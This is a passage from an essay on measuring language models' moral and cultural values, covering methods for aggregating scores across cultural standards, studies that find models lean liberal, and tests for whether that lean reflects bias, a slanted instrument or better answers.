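Researchers split votes from a large public leaderboard by the language of the prompt. When they pooled all the votes, their method selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they instead looked for the mix of models whose lowest win rate in any language group was as high as possible, it selected Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The worst-off groups gained from this change, while the best-off groups lost a little.

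Worst-case scoring can mislead because it compares marks across standards, and a 60 from one culture may not mean the same as a 60 from another. If H's judges were stricter and gave every model 20 points fewer, X's lowest mark would become 50 and Y's 45, which would put X first. A weighted average would keep the models in the same order, because each would lose the same amount. But if H's judges used a wider range of marks, the gaps between models would grow, and H would have more influence on the average than its official weight suggests.

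Khalaf and colleagues also suggest letting the weights move by a limited amount, as a compromise between fixed weights and the worst case. In the illustration, X leads Y by 1.5 points when F has 50% of the weight, G 30% and H 20%. Moving 6 percentage points from F to G is enough to produce a tie. Publishing that figure would show readers how easily X could lose its lead, whereas Z would remain last under any weights.

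Levine shares Berlin's doubt about trading values off at a fixed rate, and calls combining them into one weighted sum a "category error". The objection applies to Value Compass's default average and partly to EigenBench, where each score averages over all the criteria in a constitution. A constitution with two criteria about property and one about custom therefore gives property twice the weight of custom.

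Majority voting between standards avoids adding up marks. F and H put X above Y and only G disagrees, so X would win two to one. But majorities can form a circle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Circles may be uncommon in practice. In one test in *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which ranked models on three measures of performance, majority voting gave a consistent order about 81% of the time. But the moral standards of different cultures may conflict more than those three measures do.

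### Ranking only where the standards agree

Amartya Sen argued that people don't need a complete ranking, or agreement on one correct principle, to make useful comparisons. In his best-known example, three children claim a flute. One is the only child who can play it, one is poor and has no other toys, and one made it. Different theories of justice favour different children, and Sen thought each claim had a serious argument behind it. But people who can't agree about the flute may still agree that slavery is unjust, even if their reasons differ.

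When the rule is applied to a benchmark, one model ranks above another only if it scores at least as high under every standard and higher under at least one. In the illustration, X and Y both rank above Z, but neither ranks above the other. The rule needs no weights. It uses only the order of the models within each standard, so it doesn't matter whether one culture's judges are stricter or use a wider range of marks.

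Khalaf and colleagues prove a similar result for their method. If one model does better than another against every opponent in every group, the method never selects the weaker model, however the groups are weighted.

Requiring every standard to agree leaves many pairs of models undecided. If standards ordered a pair independently and at random, three standards would agree about a quarter of the time, and ten would agree about once in 500 times. In EigenBench's table, kindness and deep ecology order 21 of the 28 pairs the same way. When conservatism is added, all three agree on only five pairs: Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen 3 and GPT 4.1, and Claude 4 Sonnet above GPT 4.1, DeepSeek v3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Some of these orderings depend on gaps of only four points, which are too small to rely on.

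An undecided pair isn't necessarily incomparable in the philosophers' sense, since one of the standards may be wrong. The choice of standards is very important because, under a unanimity rule, any one of them can block a ranking. For example, a single standard that rewards officials for appointing their nephews could prevent a model that appoints on merit from ranking above one that doesn't. Sen wanted to count only claims that survive open public reasoning, but people will disagree about which claims those are.

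Researchers could weaken the veto by requiring only, say, 90% of the standards to rank a pair the same way. More pairs would have an order, but with ten or more models, circles would become possible again. Researchers could also ignore differences smaller than the margin of error, so that a standard blocks a ranking only when the other model scores clearly higher under it. For pairs that remain undecided, a benchmark can publish the result under each standard, so that readers can see whether the standard they accept puts Y ahead, as G's does, or X, as F's does.

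## Interpreting the finding that models lean liberal

Most studies that place language models on a scale of human values put them towards the liberal end, where individual choice, equal rights and tolerance take priority over obedience, tradition and religious authority. Whether this lean is a fault depends on what causes it and on whether the liberal answers are good.

### Where current models stand

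In June 2026 *The Economist* put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 models from American, Chinese and European developers and placed them on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that 24 of them fell in the self-expression half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash scored higher on self-expression than Sweden, the highest-scoring country. The exception was Talkie, whose training text all dates from before 1931. It gave more conservative answers, though they were still less traditional than those of people in countries across Latin America and Africa. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* adds that the questions were in English and that OpenAI's GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country on the map.

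*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) had 17 models choose among ten pieces of advice for each of 2,182 everyday dilemmas from CDEval, the benchmark built on Hofstede's dimensions. Each piece of advice represented one of the GLOBE project's ten cultural regions, without naming it. Random choices would have given each region a 10% share. Every model chose the Nordic advice most often, 20.2% of the time on average, with a range from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, models chose the advice for Eastern Europe (5.6%) and the Middle East and North Africa (5.8%) least often.

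*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested what models know about moral views in different countries. Twenty models rated how acceptable behaviours such as divorce are in each country, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their ratings correlated with survey averages at 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others.

The other study is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail et al., 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026), the researchers asked several GPT models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire, and compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people. The models overestimated how much people care about moral values in countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria,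 Morocco and Indonesia. Both studies used older models, including GPT-4o, so the size of the errors may have changed.

National averages hide differences within countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, therefore compared ten models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey, from 29 European countries and Israel. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer. For one person and one question,

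alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

so a difference of one step on a five-option question scores 0.80. They then averaged over the questions.

Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians farthest, with a gap of 0.09, or a little under half a step per question on a five-option scale. Protestants were 0.05 closer than Muslims, and the people most at ease with their household income were 0.04 closer than those who struggled most. More educated people were also closer. But people on farms and in the countryside matched the models better than people in big cities did. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to make the countries alike in education, religion, income and other characteristics, the differences between countries hardly shrank.

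These results have three possible explanations, and more than one may be right:

- **Biased models.** Training pushed the models towards liberal answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the merits of those answers.
- **A slanted instrument.** The questions or the scoring make a model look more liberal than it is.
- **Better answers.** On some questions the liberal answer is better than the alternatives.

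### What would show that the models are biased

If the training is responsible, changing it should change the answers. Talkie's answers suggest that it does, but one model isn't enough to establish the cause, because Talkie may differ from the other 24 in size and later training as well as in the texts it learned from. *The Economist*, as quoted by Newstream, also points to post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model to follow instructions and safety rules. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same questions before and after that stage. If the lean appeared only afterwards, it would probably come from the developers' choices, though those choices might still be good ones.

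Double standards would be better evidence of bias. Suppose a model's answers allow a secular school to turn away teachers who reject its principles, but don't allow a religious school to do the same. If the two cases differ in nothing else that matters, the model is treating religious people worse, and we can see this without deciding whether schools should be allowed to turn such teachers away.

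Mistakes about what people believe are also evidence of bias, whatever one thinks of liberal values, because they can be checked against surveys. In Zewail's study, the models underestimated concern for purity in most countries, as one would expect if they projected liberal values onto everyone. But they also underestimated concern for equality, and they overestimated respect for authority in Western countries, so their mistakes don't look like a liberal projection.

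Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the human data. If people in one country tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, a model that predicted their actual views perfectly would seem to underestimate how much they agree. Zewail's team repeated the study in local languages in nine countries and found the same pattern, so language alone is unlikely to explain it. But people can also agree too readily in their own language.

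The correlations in EvalMORAAL are less informative about a liberal lean. If a model rated every behaviour 0.2 points more acceptable in Nigeria than Nigerians do, its correlation with Nigerian opinion could still be perfect. Where people condemn nearly all the behaviours, their answers vary little from topic to topic, which tends to lower the correlation even if the model's errors are no larger. The gap between 0.82 and 0.61 shows that the models tracked Western opinion better, but it doesn't show whether their ratings elsewhere were too permissive or too strict.

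### What would show that the instrument rewards liberal answers

Many survey questions ask whether something is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A program that picked numbers at random would average 5.5. In a country where the average answer about homosexuality is 2, that program would look liberal, although it has no views. Researchers should therefore plot two simulated respondents on the same map as the models, one that answers at random and one that always picks the middle option.

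Wightman and colleagues tested whether some groups seemed closer to the models only because those groups gave less extreme answers, by calculating how well a model that always picked the middle option would match their respondents. They concluded that less extreme answers don't explain their main findings, though they may explain part of the pattern, especially for Claude Opus 4.7 and one of the Mistral models, which tended to answer near the middle. A habit of choosing the middle also can't explain why a model would be more liberal than Sweden if most Swedes already choose the liberal end of the scale.

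A model's position beyond Sweden is less extreme than it sounds, because Sweden's position is an average over people who disagree with one another, while the model's comes from a single respondent. Any Swede who gives the liberal answer to every question also lies beyond Sweden's average.

The survey behind the map also includes questions that suit people better than programs, such as how important God is in the respondent's life and whether they have signed a petition or might do so. A model that says God plays no part in its life may only be describing itself accurately, but the answer counts as secular. To distinguish self-description from secular values, researchers could ask the model what part religion ought to play in a believer's life or in public decisions.

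The results also depend on the choice of questions. For most of the models in the Ghent study, a respondent's country by itself explained between 15% and 22% of the variation in alignment. When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 questions based on Schwartz's values, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. The full set also covers practical disputes on which countries differ widely, such as the rights of gay couples. The researchers also dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered, many of them on controversial topics, so the results partly depend on which questions the most cautious model would answer.

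The language of the questions can have a similar effect. Han and Liu gave four models 260 World Values Survey questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and found that the answers grouped by language more than by model. *The Economist*, CCD-Bench and the Ghent study all used English, so their results may not hold for the same models in other languages.

Another problem with CCD-Bench is that nobody tested whether the Nordic answers were simply better advice or better written. OpenAI's o3 wrote all ten answers to each dilemma from numerical profiles of the regions, and a human annotator checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its region. Rahman and Salam rotated the options, so their order made little difference. The models' stated reasons don't settle whether they chose the Nordic answers for their values or their quality. Their explanations mentioned loyalty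 to family and close groups 38.2% of the time and gender equality only 5.7% of the time. The models also chose the sub-Saharan African answers (11.5%) slightly more often than those for the English-speaking countries (11.3%), which is hard to explain as a general preference for the liberal West.

Researchers could ask people from all ten regions to choose among the same answers. If Egyptians picked the Nordic answer about as often as the models do, its popularity would probably come from how o3 wrote it. If they mostly picked the Middle Eastern one, the models' preference would need another explanation.

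### What would show that the liberal answer is better

Deciding whether a liberal answer is impartial takes a moral argument for each question, because surveys can't show it. One World Values Survey item states that when jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women. Most people who agree would presumably reject the same statement with "men" and "women" swapped, so sex alone changes their judgment. Someone who rejects both versions passes the swap test, because their answer doesn't depend on which sex is favored. If sex is among the attributes that shouldn't count, the liberal answer, which is to reject the statement, is the impartial one.

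A defender of the statement may reply that men usually support a family. But that is a reason to favour people with dependants, which would put a widow with three children ahead of a bachelor, whereas the statement puts the bachelor first. This objection doesn't rely on liberal premises about freedom, so someone who values family duty above individual choice could accept it. Someone who thinks that men and women have different callings would still reject it, because on that view sex is relevant to who should have priority.

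The same method doesn't answer many other questions. Equal regard for everyone doesn't settle whether God matters. People disagree about whether a foetus deserves equal regard, so both sides of the abortion debate can claim to be impartial. Anyone claiming that liberal answers are better in general would need separate arguments for these questions.

Better reasons might explain a model's liberal lean if it were strong on the jobs question and absent on questions where no comparable argument exists. If it were equally strong on all of them, a general habit would be more likely. Even the first pattern wouldn't prove that the model reasoned well, since it could have copied good answers from its training data.

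The news agency Mediafax reports that many Chinese models also give progressive answers on same-sex marriage and gun control, which counts against the idea that American companies alone are responsible for the liberal lean. But agreement between models from different countries adds little independent evidence, because they may learn from much of the same text.

### Why distance from average opinion can't decide

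Suppose 30% of a country's people reject the statement about men and jobs, and a model rejects it in 90% of its answers. The gap of 60 percentage points would be the same whether the training text overrepresented one outlook, a poor translation confused the human respondents, or most of the population was wrong.

To find the cause of the gap, researchers need to change something besides the population they compare the model with, such as the survey's translation or the model's training text. If correcting the translation and asking people again closed the gap, the original translation was at fault. If a second model trained on different text closed it, the first model's training text was at least partly responsible. Neither result would show whether men have more right to a job than women.

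Distance can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose the share of people who reject the statement rises from 30% to 90% over a generation. The model would go from 60 points away to a perfect match without changing its answers, and the arguments about women and work would be no better or worse than before. A small distance also doesn't show that a model is unbiased, because the model may have picked up a prejudice that most of the population shares.

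### Testing whether an impartiality benchmark measures liberalism

A benchmark built on impartiality can give liberal models high marks for being liberal rather than impartial. Suppose an item asks whether foreign residents should have the same right as citizens to criticise the government, and only "yes" earns the mark. An authoritarian who thinks neither group should have this right would lose the mark despite treating both groups alike.

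Researchers can begin by scoring a set of models on impartiality and on emancipative values and correlating the two scores. A high correlation is a reason to suspect that the benchmark is faulty, but it isn't proof, because developers may train the same models to be both impartial and liberal. A low correlation doesn't rule out a fault, because random error in either score would also lower the correlation.

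Mozi's followers were impartial but not liberal, and some liberal nationalists put compatriots first. Researchers can next separate impartiality from liberalism by instructing a model to answer as each of four characters, one for each combination of the two traits. The numbers below are invented.

| Character | Emancipative score (0 to 1) | Impartiality score if the benchmark passes (0 to 100) | Impartiality score if it fails (0 to 100) |
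|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal who weighs everyone equally | 0.85 | 90 | 90 |
| Authoritarian who weighs everyone equally | 0.25 | 88 | 50 |
| Liberal who favours compatriots | 0.82 | 45 | 80 |
| Authoritarian who favours compatriots | 0.20 | 42 | 40 |

In the passing column, weighing everyone equally raises the score by 45 points among liberals (90 − 45) and by 46 among authoritarians (88 − 42), while being liberal raises it by only 2 or 3 points. In the failing column, weighing everyone equally adds 10 points and being liberal adds 40, so that benchmark mostly measures liberalism. It would rank a liberal who favours compatriots well above an authoritarian who weighs everyone equally.

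The test works only if the model plays the characters properly. A model told to play an authoritarian may also become hostile to foreigners, because authoritarianism and xenophobia often appear together in stories and news reports. The impartial authoritarian would then score badly even on a good benchmark. A separate task can check for this. For example, researchers could ask each character to divide $1,000 between a compatriot and a foreigner who are equally well off. The two impartial characters should split it about evenly.

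Real people would be better than characters. Suitable people should be easy to find in poorer countries, where Cappelen and colleagues' survey found very little connection between even-handedness and political views.

If a benchmark fails, its designers can rewrite the items on which the impartial authoritarian loses marks so that the options are equally liberal or illiberal. For example, an item might have an official choose between a curfew for all residents and a curfew for foreigners only. Both options are restrictive, but only the second depends on nationality.

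CCD-Bench, EvalMORAAL and the Ghent study did not run this test, and they don't score impartiality. EigenBench has part of the setup this test needs, because Chang and colleagues gave models characters such as a utilitarian and a Taoist, but they didn't vary impartiality and liberalism separately. Until an impartiality benchmark has a published result like the one in the passing column, readers can't rule out that it ranks the most liberal models highest.

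### Whether local fit is a safer goal

People who dislike the liberal lean often want models to match the values of the society that uses them. There are good cases for this, such as Dolan's example of a mental health chatbot that puts individual boundaries ahead of family loyalty. Its advice may be poor for someone in East Asia whose life is closely tied to her family's.

But matching a society also means matching how it treats its minorities. *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (2024) lists a European Social Survey item on whether respondents would be ashamed of a gay or lesbian relative. Suppose 70% of people in some country say they would be, and a father there asks a model how to respond to his son, who has just come out as gay. A model that perfectly matched local opinion would usually tell the father that shame is appropriate. The son belongs to the same society, but he and others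 like him are too few to have much influence on the average.

Fitting a model to smaller groups instead of countries recreates the problem within each group, because every group large enough to survey has minorities of its own. In the Ghent study, Muslims were the group farthest from the models. A developer could bring a model closer to the average views of European Muslims, but that average would give little weight to the views of gay Muslims, as the national average did.

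Pluralists reply that this objection applies only to a crude version of their view, in which a model adopts the majority's opinion. Wightman and colleagues describe pluralistic alignment as an attempt to take several perspectives into account and build systems that serve people with different needs. Such a model could tell the father what his religious neighbours are likely to think, what other believers and gay people in his country say, and how he might keep his faith and his relationship with his son. Many pluralists also accept limits. Wong, for example, thinks many moralities are true but human nature rules others out. Such a pluralist can let local custom settle how to mourn the dead or address one's elders and still refuse to help anyone persecute a neighbour.

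This is a good reply, but the limits now protect the son, and local opinion can't set limits meant to overrule it. The pluralist needs a standard that applies in every society, which is what she criticised liberals for imposing. She can answer that hers is much less demanding. A rule against helping to persecute people leaves societies free to disagree about marriage, worship and the duties of children, whereas a full set of liberal values does not. It is less clear whether the rule also forbids telling the father to be ashamed, and pluralists will disagree about that.
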